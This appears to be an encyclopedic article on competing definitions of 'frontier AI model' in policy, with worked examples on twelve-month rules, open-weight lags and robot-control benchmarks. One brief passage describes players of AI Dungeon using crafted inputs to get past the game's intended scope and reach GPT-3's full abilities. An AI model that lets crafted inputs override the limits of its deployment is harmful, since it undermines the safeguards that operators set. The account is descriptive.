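# What Counts as a Frontier AI Model: Competing Definitions and Their Use in Policy

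## Where the term came from and the concepts it rests on

A frontier model is, loosely, one of the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models of its time. Lawmakers have written the term into statutes, and AI companies use it in safety pledges to governments, but there is no agreed test for which models it covers. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, described frontier models in its explainer *What is a foundation model?* (2023) as an undefined group of powerful, cutting-edge models, with "no agreed way of measuring" whether a given model belonged to the group.

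Three years later, *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (Ravindran, Venkataraghavan and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, still reported "no single agreed definition". Some of the definitions it lists compare a model with the best existing ones. Others add a condition about danger, count the computation used in training, or mix several of these. The critics it lists reject the term as hype that distracts from existing harms.

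When a law uses the term "frontier model", a company that cannot tell whether the law covers its model may pay for compliance the law doesn't require, or break the law unintentionally. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, from the Institute for Law & AI, notes that the phrase's meaning is "not self-evident" and gives this risk as a reason for careful drafting.

### Foundation, general-purpose and specialised models

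An AI model is a program that gets its behaviour from training on data rather than from rules that somebody wrote. A foundation model is one trained on broad data that developers can adapt to a wide range of tasks. Researchers at Stanford University popularised the name in 2021. The Ada Lovelace Institute gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4, which Microsoft used to build a search assistant, Duolingo to build language lessons, and Be My Eyes to build a helper for blind people. Developers can also fine-tune a foundation model, which means training it further on a smaller, specialised dataset. A laboratory at Korea University fine-tuned Google's language model BERT to produce BioBERT, which extracts information from biomedical texts. A fault in a foundation model can pass into everything that others build on it, which is a large part of why regulators took an interest in these models.

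European Union law and much policy writing use the near-equivalent term "general-purpose AI model." Google DeepMind's Gato illustrates the term, since the same model can play games, caption images, chat and control a robot arm.

A specialised model, which some writers call "narrow", does one kind of job. The institute's example is a bank's model for predicting whether a loan applicant will default, which could not also serve as a customer-service chatbot. The number of media a model handles is a poor guide to whether it is a specialised model or a foundation model. BERT, which handles only text, and Google's PaLM-E, which handles both language and images and can direct a robot arm, are both foundation models.

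A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for scoring and comparing models. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) used court records on more than 7,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, to test how well language models of increasing size could predict who would reoffend. The largest model was right 63% of the time, compared with 66% for COMPAS, a risk-scoring program whose results are in the same dataset. Ganguli and colleagues thought nobody should use language models for this purpose. They chose the task to show that a harmful ability can appear without anyone intending it, and they warned that datasets of this kind contain measurement errors and biases. A model's rank on a benchmark may not reflect its wider ability, and the Ada Lovelace Institute noted that researchers frequently dispute benchmarks of general-purpose performance.

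Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), not operations per second, which measure speed. About a decade before the paper by Ganguli and colleagues, a graduate student trained AlexNet, an image-recognition model, on one desktop machine with two graphics processors for a few thousand dollars. Over the following decade, the compute used in the largest AI experiments grew more than 300,000-fold. Policymakers often use training compute as a proxy for a model's ability, which is harder to measure, because developers can estimate compute before training starts and more compute has tended to bring more ability.

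"Frontier" describes where a model stands among other models, so none of these concepts settles what it means. "Foundation model", for example, describes how developers build a model and what others do with it afterwards. Schuett (2023) draws a similar distinction in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*: "general-purpose" emphasizes breadth, "foundation" the model's place in a supply chain, and "frontier" a comparison with existing capabilities.

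A foundation model remains one as it ages, but it may not stay at the frontier. About a year after OpenAI announced GPT-3, a burst of language models of similar size or larger followed from companies including Google, Baidu, Huawei and Naver. GPT-3 had not changed and was still a foundation model, but it no longer stood out for its size. According to the literature review *Concepts in advanced AI governance*, writers often use "foundation model", "generative AI" and "frontier AI" interchangeably.

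### How the word spread

"Frontier" described advanced technology long before it was applied to AI. Brigitte Nerlich's blog post *Frontier AI* (2023), published on Making Science Public, traces the word's history and notes that the Oxford English Dictionary quotes a 1955 magazine article describing guided missiles as "frontier technology". The earliest uses of "frontier AI" that Nerlich found in a database of news reports date from around 2018. *China Daily* used the phrase in March 2018 in reporting the Chinese science minister's plans for training experts, and a month later *CIO Magazine* wrote of "frontier AI research such as deep learning". Nerlich's search of academic articles returned only nine results, the earliest a 2019 paper by Chinese authors on medical AI. In the passages Nerlich quotes, "frontier" describes research or technology in general, not yet a class of models.

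In a 2022 footnote, Ganguli and colleagues called AlexNet "a frontier model in terms of computational consumption" for its time. This usage differs strikingly from later ones, because AlexNet was a specialised model that did little besides recognise images, and the footnote does not suggest that it was dangerous. AlexNet qualified by one measure, the amount of computation it used compared with other models of the same period.

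Anthropic used the word more loosely in March 2023, when its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gave the need for safety research on "frontier" systems as a major reason for the company's existence. The word was in quotation marks and undefined, but the argument around it was mostly about size: large models behave differently from small ones, and some safety methods work only on large ones.

In May 2023, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues "loosely" defined a frontier model in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*. It had to come close to, or exceed, the average capabilities of the most capable existing models, and it had to differ from other models in its scale, design or mix of abilities. The second condition reflects their concern with risk, because researchers understand a novel model less well than a familiar one. It also excludes a model that matches the most capable ones but has the same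 scale, design and mix of abilities. Shevlane and colleagues admitted that working out "average capabilities" would take many judgement calls about which tests to include and how to weight them.

In July 2023, Anderljung, Barnhart and 22 co-authors from companies, universities and think tanks made danger part of the definition. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, they defined frontier models as highly capable foundation models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. They also wrote that the definition was not precise enough for regulators to use.

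Later that month Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body, announced in OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum* (2023). Its membership rule again defined frontier models by comparison with existing models, without considering danger. Confino (2023), in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members*, described the new body as a trade organisation that meant to help craft regulation. Within one month, the word had been defined differently in a proposal for regulating companies and in the founding announcement of those companies' own group.

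The British government then brought the term into diplomacy. In April 2023 it had announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. The taskforce's chair, Ian Hogarth, was already speaking of frontier models by July, and in September the government renamed the body the Frontier AI Taskforce, with a definition that followed the danger-based one almost word for word. But the government used a different definition for the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November. As quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, it covered general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models" and did not mention danger.

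In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries and the European Union agreed on a different account of the frontier, which included general-purpose models "as well as relevant specific narrow AI" capable of causing harm. It was the third account of the term that the UK government had put its name to in about two months.

The summit also set off an argument about who had invented the term. Jack Stilgoe, an advocate of responsible AI, wrote that OpenAI had coined it and that the government had let industry set the agenda. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk, asked for evidence and said the first proper definition he could find was in the July paper, most of whose authors did not work for OpenAI. The record is against Stilgoe on who coined the term, since the phrase was in print by 2018 and the definition from Shevlane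 and colleagues predates the July paper by two months. His complaint about industry influence does not depend on who coined it. Staff of the leading laboratories helped to write both of the 2023 research papers, and four companies wrote the Forum's definition. Making Science Public compares the word to the duck-rabbit drawing, because it can suggest either pioneering work or a possible catastrophe. That ambiguity probably helped the term spread, as a company could accept the label as a compliment while a regulator took it as a warning.

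Companies did accept it. In the revised text of the article on internal audit, Schuett counts sixteen that agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the next summit, in Seoul in 2024.

### Three questions that separate the definitions

The standard for a frontier model can be relative or fixed. Under a relative standard, a model qualifies by comparison with its rivals and drops out when they overtake it. A fixed standard sets a level, such as an amount of compute or a particular ability, and any model that reaches it stays in the category, even if it later becomes ordinary.

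The two are easy to confuse because a fixed number can begin as a way of expressing a relative idea. Schuett defines frontier models by comparison with the most advanced ones, then suggests that a compute threshold, such as 10^26 FLOP, could put the definition into practice. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the same figure, which was more than any model had needed for training when the order appeared. Once developers routinely train past such a threshold, it no longer identifies the most advanced models, though the models above it may still be worth regulating.

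Definitions also differ on whether the standard concerns general ability or particular tasks. The Forum requires a frontier model to perform a wide variety of tasks. Anderljung and colleagues also exclude specialised models, even dangerous ones, arguing that more targeted rules would suit them better. A model that predicts the toxicity of chemical compounds falls outside their definition, but it could count under the wording agreed at Bletchley if its abilities matched those of the most advanced models. Anderljung and colleagues do include a foundation model if somebody could fine-tune it to pose a severe risk in a single narrow field.

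The label might apply to a model, a system built on the model, or the organisation that developed it. The Seoul commitments, as Ravindran and colleagues report them, cover "models or systems". The distinction matters in cases such as AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game whose makers had fine-tuned GPT-3 to run it. Ganguli and colleagues describe how players, with the right inputs, could get the game to discuss any topic, which in effect gave them a back door to GPT-3. Anyone judging the system by its purpose would have called it a specialised entertainment product, even though the underlying model kept its full range of abilities.

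The term "frontier" also describes developers, because some duties, such as setting up an audit team, can only fall on an organisation. Schuett defines a frontier AI developer as any organisation that develops frontier models. He argues that each one needs an internal audit team, independent of senior management and reporting to the board, to check how well the company manages risk.

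## Frontier as the current state of the art

Relative definitions of a frontier model contain no fixed number, so nobody has to rewrite them as the technology improves. They differ mainly in how far behind the leading model a model can be and still count as frontier.

### The wording of the relative definitions

In May 2023, Shevlane and colleagues defined a frontier model as a novel model that at least comes close to the average capability of the most capable existing models. The capability requirement is lenient because that average is below the level of the best model in the group. They did not specify how close a model must come or how many models belong in the group. The novelty requirement narrows the category.

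The British government's test for the Bletchley summit, whether a model could "match or exceed" today's most advanced models, used neither the average nor the novelty condition. Taken literally, the test is circular, because someone has to identify the most advanced models before anyone can apply it. Officials wrote in *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) that they were still working to identify where the frontier lay. A government discussion paper for the same summit gave the language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard as the main examples. These models are unlikely to have been exactly equal in capability, so officials seem to have read "match" loosely.

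The companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024 accepted almost the same sentence as the British text. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the copy in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, has "models or systems" where the British version had only models, and it omits "today's". Both changes suit a lasting promise, because companies sell systems, which include the tools and software around a model, and "today's most advanced models" could have been taken to mean those of 2023.

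For membership purposes, the Frontier Model Forum counts a general-purpose model as frontier if it outperforms "all other models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months", on either ordinary performance benchmarks or tests of high-risk capabilities. The Forum deliberately made this rule broader than the current state of the art so that more organisations able to contribute to its work could join.

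Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, use a similar rule to decide which companies independent auditors should examine. They count a general-purpose model or system as frontier if it is at most a year behind the best on a wide range of general benchmarks. They measure ability rather than computing power or spending because ability bears more directly on risk. They say their definition differs from the Forum's mainly because it includes systems. A company that greatly extends an existing frontier model's abilities, through further training or by adding software tools, therefore also counts as a frontier developer.

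### A worked example

Suppose there are six general-purpose models in December 2026, and everyone accepts a single score as the measure of their ability. (Real measures disagree, which is a separate problem.) Only two of them, S and U, have been on general release for more than a year.

| Model | Score | Over a year on release | Matches or exceeds the best | Forum's rule | One-year rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
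| P | 90 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Q | 75 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| R | 62 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| S | 60 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| T | 58 | No | No | No | No |
| U | 50 | Yes | No | No | No |

On a strict reading of "match or exceed the most advanced", only P qualifies. Q is fifteen points behind, and the wording does not specify how close it would have to be to qualify.

The Forum's threshold is the best score among the year-old models, which is 60, scored by S. P, Q and R all beat it. S also qualifies because of the word "other", since it outperforms U, the only other year-old model. Without that word, S would have to outperform itself. T is newer than S but falls two points short of the threshold.

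The one-year rule gives the same four models. The best score available a year earlier was 60, so any model at 60 or above is no more than a year behind. The two rules differ only for a new model that scores exactly 60, which would meet Brundage and colleagues' rule but not the Forum's, because it would equal S without outperforming it.

Even if all six models are different enough to meet the novelty condition, which ones qualify under the definition from Shevlane and colleagues depends on how many count as the "most capable existing models." If the top three count, their average is about 76, which P exceeds and Q almost reaches. If only P counts, the average is 90 and Q probably does not qualify.

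Now suppose S had scored 88. The bar rises to 88, and both twelve-month rules admit only P and S. Q and R no longer count, although their abilities have not changed. If S had scored 55 instead, T would have joined and the category would have had five members. The category therefore shrinks when progress is slow and grows when it is fast. In an appendix on the limits of their definition, Brundage and colleagues warn that a slowdown in general capability scores would leave very few systems in scope. This is awkward for a regulator, because a model that drops out when progress slows is no safer than it was.

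In the example, S remains a frontier model until the first model that overtook it has been out for a year. A model that never led the field may have much less time. If Q came out eleven months ago, R has one month left, even if its developer released it yesterday.

### How much ability fits into a year

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, tracks progress by time horizon, the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that time horizons double about every 3.6 months, or grow about tenfold in a year. At that pace, two models can both count as frontier under a twelve-month rule even if one handles tasks about ten times as long as the other can.

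AI capabilities used to advance less in a year than they do now. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that time horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025, which is slightly under fourfold annual growth. A definition that allows a fixed lag in time therefore now tolerates a much larger lag in ability.

The tenfold figure is approximate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A 10% change either way from 3.6 months would put the yearly factor between about 8 and 13. But Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which also fitted its figure to METR's data, gives a slower doubling time of 5.5 months for closed models, whose parameters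 their developers keep private. That would make the yearly factor only about 4.5.

Results for individual models suggest something in between, or towards the lower end. Cotra reports that the longest time horizon METR had measured as of January 2026 was about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. By November, Kinniment and colleagues put the best public models at up to 27 hours, a little over five times as long, but they used newer and harder tasks, so the comparison is rough. Measurements at this length are also uncertain. Cotra gives the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, a horizon of about twelve hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

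Multiplying task length by the same factor does not always require the same gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks taking a human 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The leading models now work on tasks much longer than 30 minutes, and at those lengths multiplying the task length does mean a real increase in difficulty.

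Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, was in the same position as S in the example by December 2026. Newer models had far surpassed it, but on METR's measure it was the best model more than a year old, so the Forum's rule would still have included it. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, so the rule would no longer include Opus 4.5 by about February 2027.

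### Open-weight models

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download. The best open-weight models trail the best closed models by a few months, which makes them a useful test of the definitions.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap between open-weight and closed models on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. It takes an open-weight model's score and counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with a score of 368. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, which a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

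Neither matches the most advanced model, so a strict reading of the Seoul wording excludes both. Both are well under a year behind it, as earlier flagship releases were when they appeared. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind and DeepSeek-R1 was 130.

These models will not stay in the category for long, however, because the year is counted from when closed models reached the same level. Claude Fable 5 reached Ergo's level in June 2026, so on this index Ergo will fall more than a year behind in June 2027, about six months after Amazon published its weights on 1 December. Kimi will fall more than a year behind in September.

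Kimi is a harder case for "match or exceed" than Raschka's figures suggest. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that Artificial Analysis scored it at 55 at its launch on 23 October. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58, while Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 each scored 53. Kimi therefore qualified that day if "the most advanced models" means a leading group, but not if it means the single best model. Six weeks later, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026) put it 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis occasionally revises the tests in that index, so the two gaps may not be strictly comparable. Even so, any legal advice in October that Kimi was a frontier model might have been out of date by December.

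Other estimates of how far open-weight models lag leave more doubt about whether they count as frontier under the twelve-month rules. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months, and Mozilla puts it at about 4.4. But *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones, whose data outsiders cannot see. If a typical leading open-weight model fell another two to four months behind on the private tests, it would no longer qualify.

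The rules attached to a definition may not apply to every model that meets it. Brundage and colleagues define the frontier by performance, which includes Kimi and Ergo, but they design their audits for closed models. Much of their proposal is about how auditors can get access to confidential material, and access is less of an obstacle when the developer has published the weights.

### Models that the public cannot use

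Suppose the example included a seventh model, Z, which scores 97 and can be used only by staff of the laboratory that built it. Z would then be the most advanced model. On the strict reading, P would no longer count as a frontier model because it would not match Z, even though P's developer may not know that Z exists.

The Forum's rule handles this case better. Z counts as a frontier model because it outperforms every year-old rival, but it does not raise the standard for other models because it has not been widely deployed. The one-year rule leaves open whether an unreleased model can set the state of the art. If it can, public models are further behind than they appear. Raschka similarly cautions that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

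*What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026) reports that in spring 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI limited their latest models to selected companies and organisations because the models were so effective at cyberattack and defence. A model on restricted release is arguably not "widely deployed". If so, its twelve-month period never starts, and it can stay well ahead of all other models without affecting which of them qualify.

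Outsiders are unlikely to be able to rank unreleased models themselves. Anthropic gave METR unusual access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), so that METR could judge how far AI was speeding up research at the company. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that the material could help other AI developers move faster. METR still published its main conclusions about risk, and it had not set out to rank models. But if an invited assessor cannot publish such evidence, a rival company is unlikely to learn how its own model compares with unreleased ones.

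### A published list

In a memo published by the American think tank Third Way in May 2026, Sexton describes frontier models as the state of the art but gives no cut-off. The memo names seven: ChatGPT-5.5 from OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.7 from Anthropic, Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google, Muse Spark from Meta, Grok 4.3 from xAI, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V4.

Sexton's list is too long for the strict reading because it includes DeepSeek V4. In the discussion under *How far behind are open models?*, a reader placed the Pro version level with closed models from November 2025, about five months before its release. The list is also too short for a twelve-month rule because it omits Claude Opus 4.6, which was then about three months old and had a twelve-hour time horizon, longer than that of any model at least a year old. Sexton also leaves out the restricted models that the memo mentions.

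Each of the seven is a recent, generally available model from a different prominent company. Such a list is easy to compile and useful to a reader who wants to know the main competitors. But compiling it requires first deciding which companies belong at the frontier, and Sexton does not explain how to do that.

### Why the rules suit pledges better than duties

A vague definition does little harm in a voluntary pledge, because the companies identify themselves by signing. The Seoul document names its sixteen signatories, which include IBM, Naver and Samsung Electronics as well as the best-known AI laboratories. They promised to publish a safety framework, to set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. These promises cover only frontier models and systems, so on the strict reading they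 did not yet apply to most signatories.

Whether a company publishes a frontier safety policy seems to have depended more on its willingness to accept the "frontier" label than on its rank. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), as updated in December 2025, lists twelve companies with published policies. They include Naver, Cohere and G42, none of which has a model on Sexton's list. Mistral signed at Seoul and has a model on Sexton's list, but it is not one of the twelve.

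An industry body can tolerate imprecise membership criteria for a similar reason. If the Forum admits a company whose model is slightly behind, it gains another contributor. Restricting membership to the current leader would change who was eligible with almost every major release, and the twelve-month window gives members time to catch up.

A legal duty is more demanding because a developer has to know whether it applies before acting. Even under the voluntary Seoul pledge, companies are expected to assess risks before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training, when nobody can yet measure what the finished model will do. A company unsure whether its model qualifies can still keep a voluntary promise by treating it as a frontier model. If there were penalties, the company would have to forecast its own model's score and, under "match or exceed", its rivals' scores on the day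 of release.

The twelve-month rules remove part of that uncertainty, because every model that will be a year old by December 2027 has already been released by December 2026. In the example, a developer in December 2026 can therefore tell that the bar will rise from 60 to 90 over the next year, and can work out when from the release dates of Q and R. The "match or exceed" test gives no such notice, because a competitor's new release can raise the bar at any time.

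The score of the developer's own model remains hard to predict, and it can change after release. According to the UK government discussion paper, better prompts, tools, supporting software and fine-tuning can all improve a model without much additional computing power. Users also often discover abilities that pre-release testing missed. If T's developer connected T to a web browser and its score rose from 58 to 61, the resulting system would cross the bar under the one-year rule without a new training run.

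Brundage and colleagues make the category's cutoff less abrupt by recommending more scrutiny for developers nearer the top. They recommend a basic level of auditing for frontier AI in general and want the leading companies to move to a stricter level soon. In the example, R's developer would face the basic audit and P's the stricter one.

Brundage and colleagues do not present the one-year rule as ready for a statute. They write that its merit, at least in research and policy discussion, is that it keeps attention on what systems can do. Regulators more often use proxies such as computing power, revenue and spending, partly because these are easier to administer and more predictable for companies. Brundage and colleagues want officials to be able to change whichever threshold a law adopts. They also suggest that regulators with technical knowledge could quickly exempt companies that a threshold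 covers by mistake, though they expect some imprecision to remain.

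## Best at which task? Text, robots and specialised models

Relative definitions assume that somebody can rank AI models from best to worst. But the best model at moving a robot arm may be unable to write text at all. One alternative to a single ranking is to call a model frontier if it is the most effective at some distinct task. Text generation, robotic manipulation and weather forecasting would then each have their own frontier.

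### Task-specific and general definitions

Formal definitions rarely take the task-specific view. The Bletchley Declaration comes closest, but it covers specialised models only if they could cause harm, so the world's best model at a harmless task would not qualify. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) lists "embodied intelligence" (AI that acts through a robot body) among the advances moving frontier AI from producing content towards carrying out tasks. It therefore treats robotics as a capability that frontier models are gaining rather than a field with its own frontier.

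Most definitions require general ability. The Seoul commitments, for example, specify "a wide variety of tasks". Schuett compares several published definitions, including one from 2024 that reads "the leading edge of general-purpose AI models", and treats a frontier model as a special type of general-purpose model. Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, likewise describes the term as an attempt to single out the few highly capable general-purpose models that might pose exceptionally severe risks.

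Robotics researchers also use "frontier" in the general sense, although they work in a single field. A robot policy is the program that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. *RoboColosseum* (2026) compares policies trained on robot data with "frontier AI agents". Wu, Liao and colleagues (2026) call the trained policies "robot foundation models" in *Embo-Harness*. In these papers, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra counts as a frontier model even on tasks where a trained policy beats it.

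### Four models and two tasks

Take four models that have each sat one test of text generation and one of robotics, both marked out of 100.

| Model | Text | Robotics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 20 | 55 |
| B | 85 | 60 | 72.5 |
| C | 40 | 75 | 57.5 |
| D | 80 | 55 | 67.5 |

If a frontier model is one that is best at some task, A and C qualify but B does not, even though B scores only five points below A in text and forty points above A in robotics.

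A looser rule includes any model that no single rival beats on both tests. Economists call the set of these models the Pareto frontier. It includes A, B and C but not D, because B beats D on both tests.

B has the highest average, though it is best at neither task. D has the second-highest average, ahead of A and C, but both of the other rules exclude it.

The average depends on how much each test counts. If text has a weight of *w*, between 0 and 1, and robotics has a weight of 1 − *w*, then A scores 20 + 70*w*, B scores 60 + 25*w* and C scores 75 − 35*w*. C comes first when *w* is below one quarter, B when it is between one quarter and eight-ninths, and A when it is higher. D never comes first because it always scores five points less than B.

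Any index that reduces several abilities to one number contains such weights, even if nobody set them deliberately. An index that averages nine text benchmarks and one robotics benchmark gives text a weight of 90%, which puts A ahead of B by 83 to 82.5. An index with no robotics benchmark gives robotics a weight of zero. The one-year rule compares models across a wide range of general benchmarks, so it depends on which benchmarks somebody chooses.

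The task-specific notion avoids weighting tasks against each other but needs a list of them. Someone could count robotics as one task or split it into pouring, folding and stacking, and each split gives models another chance to be the best at something. With a long enough list, ordinary models would qualify as frontier models.

Real general-purpose models are likely to be better at some tasks than others too. According to Ravindran and colleagues, recent gains have come largely from further training on specific tasks, which depends heavily on people designing a reward for each one. A general model's strengths therefore depend partly on which tasks its developer chose to reward.

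### General models that control robot arms

Until recently, almost every model that did well at robotics had been trained for robotics. Developers typically start with a model that handles images and text, then train it further on recorded demonstrations of a robot at work. The result is a vision-language-action model. A related type, the world-action model, also predicts how the scene will change as the robot moves.

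During 2026, general models began to control robot arms directly. *From Reasoning to Action* (Espinola, Zhang and Xiang, 2026) describes a simple method. The model receives an instruction, two camera images and twelve numbers that describe the position of the arm and its gripper. It replies with a target position and a command to open or close the gripper. Ordinary software moves the arm to the target in a straight line, and the model then receives new images and chooses the next move, up to 80 times. The model has had no robot-specific training and is given no demonstrations.

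Espinola and colleagues tested six general models at three levels of reasoning effort on LIBERO-10, a benchmark of ten simulated tasks, over 1,800 attempts. GPT-6 Astra had the highest success rate at 44%, followed by Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 43%. GPT-6 Luna, from the same family as Astra, never succeeded. Success rates varied as much by task as by model. Across all the models, putting two grocery items in a basket worked in 50 to 58% of attempts, but no model ever put two mugs on the correct plates.

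Some of the failures came from the arm and its controls. On average, the arm covered only about two-thirds of the distance the model had commanded. A model that did not check where the arm had stopped would direct it to the wrong place.

Other studies compared general models with trained policies. On RoboLab-120, a set of 120 simulated tabletop tasks, Wu and colleagues measured a success rate of 83.3% for GPT-6 Astra and 42.9% for the best trained policy in their comparison. *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and Chen, 2026) reports 85.6% for a general model and 49.2% for the best trained policy it lists. The success rates of the two general models are not directly comparable, because Bagherieh and colleagues' system also used separate software to estimate depth.

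Both groups also ran tests on physical robots. Wu and colleagues' system succeeded in 15 of 20 trials on four tasks. It stacked blocks and packed fruit every time, but struggled to find a small tap switch when washing dishes and to line up a flower with the mouth of a vase. Bagherieh and colleagues reported 104 successes in 108 trials on twelve tasks.

A general model also outscored trained policies on tasks that require memory. *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (Jedlicki, Sethi and Yang, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on RoboMME, a benchmark in which the robot may have to count its own actions, keep track of a hidden object or copy a movement from a video. With the whole episode in view, the model succeeded in 92.1% of 800 attempts. The best trained policy on the public leaderboard had scored 60.8%. Human players had scored 90.5%, but they chose skills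 from a menu and a planner with full knowledge of the scene carried them out, so the comparison with people is loose.

These scores depend partly on the harness, the software that connects a model to the robot. On a sample of 20 RoboLab tasks, Wu and colleagues raised GPT-6 Astra's success rate from 43.3% to 90% with changes that included sharper images, more reasoning effort and the option to command several movements at once. Anyone ranking general models by their skill with robots would therefore have to decide which harness to use, and a poor choice could halve a model's score.

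### Where trained policies still win

In September 2026, *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) placed GPT-6 Astra and two other general models on the leaderboard of RoboDojo, another simulated benchmark, alongside 40 trained policies. The scores give partial credit for unfinished tasks. Astra had the highest average of the 43. The older GPT-5.5 came 33rd with a score of about 1 out of 100, so the ability had appeared quickly. But DM0.5, the best trained policy, beat Astra in three of the five categories.

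| Category | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | 33.4 | 15.8 |
| Precision | 12.7 | 24.8 |
| Long-horizon | 21.5 | 33.7 |
| Memory | 43.0 | 47.7 |
| Open | 34.4 | 2.4 |
| Average | 29.0 | 24.9 |

Astra's lead depends on the "open" category, where DM0.5 scored almost nothing. Without that category, DM0.5 would lead by 30.5 to 27.6. The benchmark weights its five categories equally, which is reasonable, but a factory that needed only precise work would rank DM0.5 above Astra.

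*Make Code as Policy Great Again* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists leaderboard results for five individual RoboDojo tasks. Of the systems listed, Xiaomi-Robotics-1 was best at both pouring tasks, Simate-beta at folding clothes and swapping blocks, and GPT-6 Astra at stacking blocks. Astra succeeded 88% of the time at stacking blocks but only 8% at pouring liquid into a cup. Its average was 34.4%, far below Simate-beta's 58.1%. Another trained policy, Liber-0 Preview, had the second-highest average without leading on any of the five tasks, much like model D in the example.

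Better tools narrowed this gap. Ge and colleagues had one AI model write small programs, each for a complete movement such as picking up an object and placing it elsewhere. With these programs, the combined success rate of four general models rose from 18% to 53%. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 60%, about level with Simate-beta, although it made only 25 attempts under somewhat different rules.

A trained policy had a clearer advantage in a task that required searching for a peg. In *Asymmetric On-Policy Distillation Learns In-Context Exploration*, Poddar, Bao and colleagues (2026) used a simulated arm that had to find a peg on a table, pick it up and insert it in a hole, with only the view from a camera on its wrist. They trained the policy by letting it search and fail, then teaching it what an expert program that knew the peg's position would have done next. The trained policy succeeded in about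 78% of attempts and Claude Opus 5.5 in about 50%.

Claude had considerable help from a Claude coding agent, which used the simulator and the expert program before the test to collect three demonstrations, train a vision model and tune the instructions. Searching from a limited view was only part of Claude's difficulty, because when it could see the whole scene, its success rate rose to about 65%, still well below the expert program's 90%.

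The result does not hold for every peg task. On RoboMME's peg task, Jedlicki and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra succeeded 92% of the time and the leading trained policy 6%. In that task, the robot copies a demonstration and has a fixed camera facing it as well as one on its wrist. The general model also differed from the one in the earlier result. Even "best at inserting a peg" is too vague to identify one leading model.

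The trained policy did much better than Astra on two other RoboMME tasks. In one, the robot had to press a button at the moment a moving cube crossed a target. Astra succeeded 54% of the time and the trained policy about 83%. In roughly half of its failures, Astra hit the button by accident while moving into position. In the other task, the robot had to move a cube the way a video showed. Astra again scored 54%, and the trained policy scored 81%. Astra often pushed the cube to the target but declared the task finished with its gripper still closed, and the scoring rules required it to be open. The trained policy probably learned to open the gripper by imitating the benchmark's demonstrations, so part of this gap may have little to do with skill.

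General models that control robots often struggle with tasks that need precise contact. *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench* (2026) reports that a general agent scored 73.2% on short tasks, higher than the trained policies, and followed a new combined instruction that both trained policies tested on it failed to follow. However, its success rate fell to 11.3% on tasks that required high precision while touching objects. In physical trials reported in *Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution* (Kim, Trevithick and colleagues, 2026), Claude Fable 5 failed to close a lid in all ten attempts and GPT-6 Astra succeeded twice, even with five human demonstrations to learn from.

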